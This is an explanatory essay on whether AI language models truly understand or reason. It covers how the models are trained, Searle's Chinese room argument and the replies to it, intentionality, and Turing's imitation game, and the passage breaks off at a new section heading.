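# Do machines that seem to understand or reason really do so? The as-if question about AI

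## What is being asked when people ask whether a machine really understands?

Whether machines can understand is a question in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, and it is older than today's AI systems. The mathematician Alan Turing took up a version of it in 1950, and the philosopher John Searle gave the best-known negative answer in 1980. Both were writing mostly about machines that nobody had yet built. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the question has been about products that people use at work. These products run on language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict the next piece of text and usually train further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. People say that these models understand and reason, and often add a hedge such as "as if", "mimics" or scare quotes. The dispute is over whether the models understand and reason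 without the hedge.

The programmer Simon Willison, curious about a map projection called Equal Earth, had OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra build an animation in which the Mercator map turns into the Equal Earth one. Greenland shrinks a great deal in any such animation. Suppose a viewer asks the model why, and it gives a good answer. It says that the Mercator projection stretches each place equally in both directions, and stretches places more the farther they are from the equator. At 60 degrees north the factor is 2, so areas look four times too large, and in central Greenland, at about 72 degrees, they look roughly ten times too large. Equal Earth keeps areas in proportion and distorts shapes instead. The viewer then asks what would happen to an island on the Mercator map if it moved from 60 degrees to the equator, and the model answers that it would shrink to a quarter of its drawn area. The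 viewer says, "It understands map projections."

The viewer may mean literally that the model has what a good geography teacher has, or something close enough for the same word to apply. Or the remark may be shorthand for saying that the model's answers on this subject are right and will probably continue to be. It may also be a figure of speech, like calling a car reluctant on a cold morning.

All three uses are easy to find. AZ Big Media's *I've been using AI models long enough to know*, a review of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, uses the heading "It Understands What You Mean" as shorthand for a smaller gap between what the user wanted and what the model returned. In *Fable is very good*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) credits the same model with "incredible mass", nimbleness and grace, and asks the reader's indulgence for the description, which is clearly figurative. By contrast, *A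 Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines understanding in a way that a machine could literally satisfy. Roughly, an agent understands a property of a system if the agent contains an internal model that tracks the relevant patterns in that system and can use the model to make predictions.

It is often unclear whether people who describe a model in human terms mean it literally or as shorthand for what the model does. On the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a customer from the legal software company Harvey says the model approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does", then lists things it does, such as pointing out unsupported assumptions. This list would support the comparison as shorthand, but the wording suggests something more. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Anthropic employees who had set the model Claude to work on the Riemann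 hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, told it to "believe in yourself" after a first run failed. They may have thought Claude was capable of self-doubt, or only that such prompts get results.

One way to find out what people mean by "it understands" is to ask what would make them take it back. Someone using the phrase as shorthand will take it back only if the machine's answers go wrong. Someone who means it literally might also take it back after learning how the machine produced its answers, even if they were all correct.

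### How a language model produces an answer

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how these models produce text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number. One common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be thought of as encoding the token's possible meanings. A series of layers then adjusts each vector based on the tokens around it. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

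The behaviour of the network depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program shows the network enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the quantity to reduce is

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6, so the network pays heavily for being surprised. Nothing in the formula mentions truth, maps or Greenland. Whether a network could become good at this task without acquiring something like knowledge of maps is a large part of the dispute.

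Developers then train the model further. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and developers use the ratings to make the preferred kind more likely. Developers of reasoning models also train them to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that instruction tuning and human feedback change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is a mistake to think of them as a removable filter over an unchanged model.

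After training, the model's weights stay fixed. A chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation because the product stored some text and put it back into the input. The product may also give the model a search engine or let it run programs, and these tools can matter more than the model. Lin cites a genomics test on which a model connected to scientific databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The answer to "Does it understand genomics?" may therefore depend on whether "it" means the model or the product.

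### Being about something

The model's explanation is about Greenland. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. The word does not mean doing something on purpose. Intentions have intentionality, but so do beliefs, hopes and fears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* uses the example of Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. She can believe this without ever having seen him. Her belief is a state inside her, but it is about a particular man somewhere else. How a person's inner state can be about something outside them is a puzzle even before we ask about computers.

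*Intentionality and Perception* (Jafarov 2019), a study of Searle's philosophy, sets out the three ways of talking about intentionality that Searle distinguished. Ava's belief has intrinsic intentionality because it is about Jospin in its own right and needs no one to interpret it. A printed sentence has derived intentionality. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* explains that the sentences in a book are about things only because a writer and readers take them to be. Calling a lawn thirsty is an example of as-if intentionality. The lawn wants nothing, and the remark is a colourful way of describing its capacity to absorb water. On Searle's view, as-if intentionality is not intentionality at all, not even a faint or early form of it.

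In the map example, the text on the viewer's screen is about Greenland, but so is a printed atlas, and nobody thinks an atlas has thoughts. Meaningful output shows only that people can interpret it. The open question is whether anything inside the model is about Greenland in its own right, or whether the model is like the lawn. Some philosophers reject these distinctions between kinds of intentionality. Daniel Dennett held that there is only one kind, and that things without a mental life can have it too. Searle replied that everything would then have it, because everything in nature behaves with some regularity and so behaves as if it were following a rule.

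### Strong AI, functionalism and inflationism

Searle also introduced two terms that people still use. Strong AI is the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes him. Weak AI is the claim that the computer only simulates a mind, which can still be useful, as simulating the weather is. Searle accepted weak AI but rejected strong AI, based on a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them. "Strong" doesn't refer to ability here, so a machine that outdid every human expert would still be weak AI if it only simulated thinking.

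Functionalism does the most to make strong AI plausible, because it defines a mental state by what it does in a system, not by what the system is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares functionalism with its rivals by what each requires for thought besides intelligent-seeming behaviour. Behaviourism requires nothing more. Dualism requires the right conscious experiences, and identity theory requires the right states of the nervous system. Functionalism requires that the right procedures or computations produce the behaviour. A functionalist may therefore argue that today's language models understand nothing because they use the wrong procedures, but not because they run on silicon.

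In the debate about language models, *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses "inflationism" for the view that at least some attributions of mentality to these models are correct, and "deflationism" for the view that none are. Inflationism needs only one justified attribution, even of a modest belief to a single model, whereas deflationism has to rule out every one. The paper defends a modest inflationism, which allows that models may have beliefs, desires and knowledge in an undemanding sense but calls for much more caution about consciousness.

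Inflationism differs from strong AI, which holds that the right program would be enough for understanding. Inflationism is about particular systems now in use, so someone could accept it and still think that a program alone is never enough, if they thought that a model's connections to its users and to the world supplied the rest.

### Three questions in one

"Does it really understand?" combines three questions: what understanding is, how anyone could tell that a system has it, and which words to use until the first two are settled. People who seem to disagree are often answering different questions.

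*Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, gives an example that separates the first two. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of past observations and gets 83% on a test. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², the textbook law, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. One scientist concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding, because doing well on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Another says that the test was only indirect evidence, and that EQUATION understands better because it contains the relation between time and distance. A longer test will not settle the matter, because the scientists agree about the scores and how both programs work but disagree about what understanding is.

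Two researchers may also agree that understanding requires an internal model of the right kind and still disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra has one for map projections. They need better evidence, which is hard to get. Psychologists have spent decades devising tests for infants, animals and patients with brain injuries, and *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk from January 2026, presents these tests as tools for studying AI. The speaker adds that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. A test that works well on children may therefore measure something else in a machine.

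Turing and Searle addressed different questions, so each can be right about his own. Turing described circumstances in which people would be justified in crediting a machine with thought, but he did not define thought. Some of Searle's critics argued similarly that people judge whether others understand Chinese by their behaviour, so they should judge computers by the same standard. Searle answered that the issue was not how he knew that other people have mental states but "what it is that I am attributing" to them.

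A much-cited survey contains the same mixture. In 2022 it asked researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some nontrivial sense". *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports that 51% of the 480 respondents agreed and 49% disagreed. The respondents may have been divided over what machines can do, or equally over what counts as understanding in a "nontrivial sense".

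It helps to say who is supposed to understand what. Chen and colleagues recommend the form "Does S understand T?", where S could be a trained model by itself, the same model with tools, or a model and its human user together. T needs the same care, because understanding the geometry of map projections is different from understanding why people argue about them.

People already have to write about these systems, so they must choose their words before the other two questions are settled. Keller and Eisenmann mention an editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* that recommended editing human-like descriptions of AI out of papers. Lin would keep words such as "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles. When scientists write that a model knows something, Grzankowski and colleagues prefer to take them at their word unless someone offers a more plausible reading. Grzankowski and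 colleagues know of no systematic study of what such statements mean, however. None of these policies follows directly from a view about the machines. A writer could believe that a model understands maps and still avoid the word "understands", because readers might infer that the model also has feelings.

### Why the answer matters

The viewer of the map animation has heard two good answers and wants to know whether to rely on the next one. If the model understands how projections work, it should also answer well about projections that were rare in its training data, but it may not if it has only learned many passages about Greenland. Mitchell and Krakauer similarly argue that trust in systems that drive cars, diagnose diseases or care for the elderly should depend partly on how well those systems understand the situations they deal with.

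Responsibility for a machine's mistakes depends less than one might expect on whether the machine understands. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. It did not need a theory of machine understanding to decide this. The risk is that a company can describe its software as an agent with a mind of its own and then blame the software.

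Test results also mean little unless we know which system they describe, such as a model working alone or a doctor using it. Lin reports a randomised trial from 2024 in which OpenAI's GPT-4, working alone, beat doctors using conventional resources by 16 percentage points on diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access to GPT-4 beat the same group by only 2 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. A later trial used the same cases but had doctor and model work independently, then combined their assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Neither "GPT-4 understands diagnosis" nor "GPT-4 is no help with diagnosis" is a good summary of the first trial.

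### Understanding, reasoning and consciousness

Understanding also differs from reasoning, which is roughly drawing conclusions step by step from what is given. AI systems have a strong recent record at reasoning. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave an internal version of Astra ten mathematical problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade, and it solved them for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI published versions of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. A checked proof establishes that the conclusion follows, but not that whoever produced it could explain why the result holds or what it is good for.

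In practice, people can get a result without making it intelligible. Quanta Magazine reports that in August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced the answer to a long-standing question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed and took the blame, so the episode gives little evidence of what Claude could have explained if asked for a better draft.

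Consciousness, or subjective experience, is a separate matter, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires it. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier writers tended to dismiss the idea, but some recent ones think that consciously imagining something can be essential to understanding it. A person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still grasp this far better after seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. A being without subjective experience might lack that kind of understanding but have other kinds. Grzankowski and colleagues think belief doesn't require consciousness, since on some respectable theories a belief is just an internal state with the right content and effects.

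Searle would not have accepted separating understanding from consciousness. Jafarov explains that Searle counted an unconscious belief as mental only because it could in principle become conscious. For example, a person in deep sleep still believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany. On that view, a machine that could never be conscious could not have thoughts about Greenland or anything else, however good its explanations were.

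## Why did Searle hold that a program can only act as if it understands?

In the late 1970s some AI researchers claimed that their programs already understood a little English. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) took as his example the programs of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Anyone asked whether he ate the hamburger would answer no, although that detail isn't in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a hand-built data structure that represented what people know about restaurants.

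Searle objected to two claims that supporters of strong AI made about such programs: that the machine literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand it. He added in a note that Schank might not hold either claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that in 1978 Schank meant "understand" in a fairly technical sense, namely that his program could build a linked causal chain representing what happened in the story. By 2015 Schank held that no computer can understand what you tell it.

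### The Chinese room

Searle tested the claim by imagining himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the writing is just squiggles to him. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Then they give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response. All the rules identify symbols by shape alone. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story", the third "questions", the symbols he hands back "answers", and the English rules the "program".

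After a while the rules become so good, and Searle so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He would pass Turing's 1950 test, in which a computer has to pass for a human in written conversation. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and his answers in both languages look equally good to them. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, while in Chinese he knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He has everything a programmer could give a computer, yet he understands no Chinese. So, Searle argues, a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, at least not because of the program.

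In 1948 Turing described a chess program that someone could carry out on paper without knowing how to play chess. Searle also imagined a person carrying out a program, but he asked what that person understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses his reasoning into three steps. If strong AI is true, some program gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. Much of the later dispute is over whether the man in the room is the system whose understanding matters.

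Critics also pointed out that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed, saying that he understood stories well in English, less well in French and still less well in German. But he said his argument needed only the clear cases. His car and adding machine understand nothing at all, and he put Schank's computer in the same category.

### The argument from axioms

Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the reasoning from premises that he called axioms:

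1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.

Searle's first axiom is that programs are formal, since a rule for printing and erasing 0s and 1s works the same way whatever they represent. His second is that minds have contents, since a thought about an election really is about an election. His third is that syntax (the shapes and arrangement of symbols) is not enough for semantics (what the symbols stand for). Together, these axioms imply that programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. The Chinese room supports only the third axiom, by presenting someone who has all of the syntax without any of the semantics.

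Searle then added that brains cause minds, and inferred that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's. An electric engine must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car as fast, but it need not burn petrol. Searle therefore accepted that a machine made of silicon might think, and called the question of non-biological thought "up for grabs". He denied only that a machine could think just because it ran the right program.

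Searle also supported the disputed axiom by imagining that the man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking in through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Nothing in the shuffling makes any one of these readings correct, so Searle concluded that meaning has to come from somewhere else. This argument is persuasive for a handful of symbols but less so for a conversation that lasts for hours, because reading all of it as sensible chess would require a very contrived key.

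Other critics doubt that a running program is only syntax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. This confuses the written recipe with the baking. Similarly, a program running on a computer, unlike one on a shelf, is a physical process in which one state causes another. Searle answered that supporters of strong AI regard the machine's physical features as irrelevant. This is only half right, because they accept any material, but only if its states cause one another in the pattern the program specifies. Searle could fairly reply that following a recipe makes a cake only with suitable ingredients, such as flour. The parody exposes a gap in his argument, but it gives no reason to think that programs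 are enough for minds.

### Stomachs, thermostats and lawns

People say that an automatic door knows when to open. Murphy (2014) quotes Searle's remark that his carburettor "knows when to enrich the mixture". Searle says we talk this way because tools serve our purposes, so we extend our own intentionality to them. The remarks are useful, but he thinks they are metaphors. The door doesn't have a faint grasp of its instructions that better engineering could gradually turn into a full one.

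Searle therefore denied that as-if intentionality is a kind of intentionality. Derived intentionality is different, because the Chinese answers that leave the room do mean something to the readers outside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some early critics argued from this that Searle's work in the room was meaningful whether he knew it or not. He replied that the meaning existed only in the minds of the Chinese speakers, whereas strong AI required the process to have intentionality of its own.

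Searle argued that without a line between real and as-if understanding, there would be minds everywhere. One can describe a stomach as processing information, since it takes something in, transforms it by regular steps and puts something out. If that is enough for understanding, then stomachs understand, and so do hearts and livers. Taking in information doesn't set the Chinese room apart from a stomach, because the Chinese is information only to the people outside, who could treat the digestion of the man inside as information too. A thirsty lawn would also count as having a mind, since its behaviour can be described in terms of wants. The computer scientist John McCarthy had accepted part of this consequence, writing that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought that such a theory defeated itself, because a science of the mind has to explain what people have that thermostats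 lack.

This objection works against anyone who thinks that all information processing brings a mind with it. Functionalists can instead require particular procedures, and a stomach doesn't run procedures for answering questions about hamburgers. Searle later claimed that one can read a computer program into anything, even the molecules in a wall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers, Ned Block and other philosophers replied that a real computer must also be able to respond as the program prescribes to inputs it never receives. If someone had pressed a different key, a computer running a word processor would have shown a different letter. A wall has no such dependable responses, so functionalists can deny that walls and stomachs have minds without accepting Searle's view.

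Searle's distinction between real and as-if intentionality is harder to apply to simple animals. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, imagines scientists who find one state in a spider's nervous system that represents where the fly is in the web, and another that represents the best route to it. On Searle's view, these states can really be about the fly only if the spider is conscious; otherwise the scientists are speaking metaphorically. Searle admitted that he had no idea whether fleas or snails were conscious, so the scientists could not tell whether their description was literal or metaphorical. Dennett rejected intrinsic intentionality altogether and saw no need for the distinction. A more cautious conclusion is that the distinction is real, because lawns don't want water, but that Searle offers no practical way to tell how it applies to a spider. He relies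 on the Chinese room to argue that computers, like lawns, have only as-if intentionality.

### Who or what is supposed to understand?

Defenders of the systems reply compare the man to a computer's processor. He is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the store of symbols. They say that the system understands Chinese, even though he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then contain nothing that isn't in him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle also found it absurd that combining a man who doesn't understand Chinese with some bits of paper could produce a system that does.

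The rejoinder has a logical flaw. If a person lacks an ability, it doesn't follow that every process inside the person lacks it. In an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parts of our brains solve tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls, though most people who catch one could not solve such an equation on paper. Likewise, the original room as a whole doesn't necessarily lack what one part of it lacks. Searle has a stronger point when he asks for a reason to think that the system understands. If his opponents' only reason is that the program produces good answers, they have assumed what he disputes. Neither side had therefore shown whether the system understands.

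In the virtual mind reply, running the program may create a further mind, and it is this mind that understands, rather than the man or the whole apparatus. Similarly, one games console can run two characters with different knowledge and personalities. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) borrowed names from Robert Louis Stevenson's story, calling the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does, provided that "certain other conditions for understanding" are met.

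The philosopher David Cole supported this reply by imagining that someone outside asks, in Chinese, how tall the answerer is or what they had for breakfast. The replies would not give Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it isn't Searle, so his ignorance is no evidence either way. Searle had already answered that calling the process a subsystem doesn't help, because it still has only shapes and rules, whereas the part of him that understands English knows that the stories are about restaurants. The physicist Roger Penrose also found it implausible that a person's activity could produce an understanding that didn't affect that person's consciousness.

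Cole has the stronger argument here. Searle's main evidence was that he himself would not understand, and Cole explains why that may be evidence about the wrong person. But consistent answers in somebody's voice don't establish that there is somebody there, since a character in a novel can also have a height and eat breakfast. Whether there is somebody there depends mostly on the further conditions that McCarthy leaves unnamed.

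### Cameras, water pipes and artificial neurons

Some critics concede that the program in the room understands nothing and propose to add what it lacks. In the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can see and handle hamburgers. Searle imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands no Chinese. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has given up strong AI by admitting that thought requires causal contact with the world as well as a program.

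Searle is right about that admission. But his rejoinder proves little about the robot, because it again depends on what the man understands. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the computational theory of mind, replied in 1980 that a man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of link between symbols and the world, and that other links might still be right. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which ones. So even if Searle is right about strong AI, the robot might still understand.

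In the brain simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. Searle thought this an odd proposal from people who had said that we could study the mind without studying the brain. He replies by having the man operate a set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The program tells the man which valves to turn, and Chinese answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The pipes copy the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet.

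This is one of his weaker rejoinders. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it relies not only on what he himself would understand but also on the intuition that waterworks can't understand. The encyclopedia describes a case that suggests the opposite. Otto has a disease that disables his neurons one after another, and surgeons replace them with artificial neurons that do the same job. Searle operates these by radio from his room, though neither he nor Otto knows it. Otto's behaviour never changes. If he ends up understanding nothing, it is hard to say at which replacement he stopped understanding, or why. Searle could answer that something about neurons matters besides the signals they exchange. That may be true, but he left it to future science to discover what it is.

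He also considered a robot that had a simulated brain and behaved exactly like a person. He wrote that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit this robot with thoughts until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. But neuroscientists may one day explain human behaviour in terms of cells and chemicals, and few people would then conclude that humans have no thoughts. Searle therefore needs a reason why an explanation by programs should count against a mind when an explanation by cells does not, and he relies on his original Chinese room argument to provide it.

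### The Churchlands' reply

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*. They agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but thought his argument was bad. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, compare it with an objection someone might have made to James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light and electromagnetic waves are the same thing. The objector imagines a man pumping a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the objector concludes that light must be something else. In fact the waves are there, but human eyes can't detect them because the man moves the magnet too slowly by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The Churchlands argue that failing to notice any understanding in the Chinese room is equally poor evidence that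 symbol manipulation could never produce it. They estimate that 90 percent of the support for Searle's conclusion comes from his axiom that syntax is not enough for semantics.

Searle replied that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, which explain light, whereas symbols as such can only bring about the program's next step. He also said that he had not argued much for the disputed axiom because he took it to be a logical truth. This is a large concession, because if the axiom is true by definition, the Chinese room only illustrates it and gives no evidence against people who suspect that meaning can arise from the right kind of processing.

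The Churchlands put their hopes in connectionist systems, or neural networks, in which many simple units pass signals along connections of various strengths. They argued that such a network turns one list of numbers into another and does not, at bottom, manipulate symbols according to rules, so the Chinese room argument would not apply to it even if it were sound.

Searle responded with a Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers who do the work of the network's units and connections. None of them knows any Chinese, and he says that the group as a whole has no way to learn any. Anatoly Dneprov had described a similar setup in his 1961 story "The Game", in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Churchland and Churchland were not persuaded by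 the gym, because no neuron understands English either, although a whole brain does. They calculated that a fair imitation of a human brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times the Earth's population, and doubted that anyone's intuitions about a gymnasium would apply to it.

Searle had a better argument than the Chinese gym. A machine that takes one step at a time can compute anything that a parallel network can, and in 1990 researchers usually ran their networks on such machines. One man with enough paper could therefore carry out a network's arithmetic without learning any Chinese, which means the thought experiment applies to networks too. But the Churchlands can still say, as defenders of the systems reply do, that the man's ignorance doesn't show whether the whole process understands Chinese.

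### From hand-written rules to trained networks

In 2001 the researcher Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room partly because he considered a program that could hold such a conversation to be science fiction. People now use such programs every day, and these programs are trained networks that don't follow hand-written scripts. The journalist Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that this difference defeats Searle's argument.

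Wright concludes that language models have some elements of understanding, though not all, defining understanding as the use of information-processing structures functionally comparable to those that are critical to understanding in the human brain. To explain how a model represents words, Wright describes a graph of animals with lethality on one axis and speed on the other. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). During training, a language model builds a far more complicated map, with thousands of dimensions, on which "shoe" is closer to "boot" than either is to "tree". Wright thinks a word's position on this map does a similar job to the information in a person's brain about what the word means, whereas Searle's room has only rules for turning some squiggles into other squiggles. To the objection that such a map relates words only to one another,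 Wright answers that some models can also process images. A user can point a phone at an apple, and the model will identify it and suggest desserts to make with it.

Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?*, which appeared soon after Searle died in September 2025, defends the opposite view, that the Chinese room and Searle's concept of intentionality show how AI computation differs from human thought. Searle's own rejoinders can be used to argue for this view. If the man in the room had a language model's weights on paper and instructions for the arithmetic, he could work out each Chinese token of the answer by hand. With a hundred billion weights, each used once, a single token would take him more than 3,000 years at one multiplication a second. But Searle regarded speed as irrelevant, and the man would know no more Chinese than before. He would see only an 8 and a 3, because the labels "lethality"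 and "speed" are Wright's. A picture of an apple would also reach him as numbers, as the camera's signals did in the robot.

The thought experiment therefore does apply to trained networks. Wright also omits that the first batch of Chinese writing in the original room was a script like Schank's, with organised information about restaurants, and that the man used it without understanding it. The 1980 paper does briefly mention consciousness, contrary to Wright's claim, although its main argument doesn't depend on it.

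But training strengthens the systems reply. In 1980 Searle could say that any meaning a computer seemed to have was in the minds of its programmers and users, and people had written Schank's script. No programmer decided where "tiger" should go on a language model's map. The map formed during training, and the model uses it to produce its answers. Searle had complained that defenders of the systems reply could cite only good answers as evidence, and they can now cite the map as well. The map might make the model's word "tiger" be about tigers, or it might only record how people use the word. The man in the room would be equally ignorant in either case, so his ignorance can't settle which is true.

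Asking a model whether it understands doesn't settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether it understood English words, but when asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it answered that it didn't truly understand meaning.

### What the argument establishes

Even if some system in the room understands Chinese, the man who carries out every step of the conversation does not. Good answers therefore don't show which thing understands, if anything does. Anyone who infers "it understands" from "it talks as if it understands" has to say which system they mean and cite some fact about it, beyond its answers, that makes its states refer to hamburgers. The fact might concern how the system is organised, how it came to be that way or how it is connected to the world.

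In 2002 the AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt thought Searle had refuted the thesis that any program that passes Turing's test must understand, but not the thesis that someone could write a program that meets the ordinary criteria for understanding. Searle described his target in similar terms, as the view that computers with the right programs must be thinking, not merely that they might be. Someone who believes that GPT-6 Astra understands map projections need not believe that water pipes running the same program would understand them too. The Chinese room does not refute that person's belief, but they will need more support for it than the model's correct answers about Greenland.

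## If treating a machine as a thinker predicts what it does, is it a thinker?

We can't observe other people's thoughts directly, so we credit them with beliefs and understanding based on what they say and do. If that evidence is good enough for people, someone might ask why it isn't good enough for GPT-6 Astra. Turing used this comparison in 1950 to defend the idea of a thinking machine. Dennett later made the bolder claim that something has beliefs just if others can predict its behavior by attributing those beliefs to it, and that having beliefs is nothing more than this.

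### Turing's game and the polite convention

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game to replace it. A man and a woman type answers to an interrogator in another room, who must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and people do now speak that way, though others still disagree with them.

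Success in the game was supposed to count in a machine's favour, but failure would prove little, because a machine might think in its own way and be bad at passing for human. A man pretending to be a machine would likewise give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

Turing argued for the imitation game in his answer to Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and each of us should also doubt that other people think. In practice we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing saw no good reason to withhold it from a machine that talked well enough.

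Turing also gave an example of how well the machine would have to converse. An examiner asks why its sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the machine answers that the line wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, it answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Teachers use such questions to find out whether a student understands something or has only learnt it by heart. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signals of feeling as "an easy contrivance", and Turing took him to mean devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet. Turing doubted that Jefferson would say the same of a machine that could answer the examiner this way.

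Searle objected to such comparisons by distinguishing what it means to say that other people think from how we know that they do. A doctor may recognise measles by the rash, but measles is an infection, and something else could cause the same rash. Similarly, behaviour might be our only evidence of thought without being thought itself.

Searle's distinction is sound, but it doesn't make the evidence worthless. Anyone who accepts good conversation as evidence of thought in people but rejects it in machines needs a reason for the difference. One reason is that other people have brains like mine and learned to talk much as I did, so whatever produces my words probably produces theirs. A language model is built differently, and its developers trained it to continue text that people wrote, so it would sound like a person whether or not it had anything like a person's thoughts. Its conversation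 is therefore weaker evidence of thought than the same conversation from a neighbour, though it may still be evidence.

### Predicting a chess program

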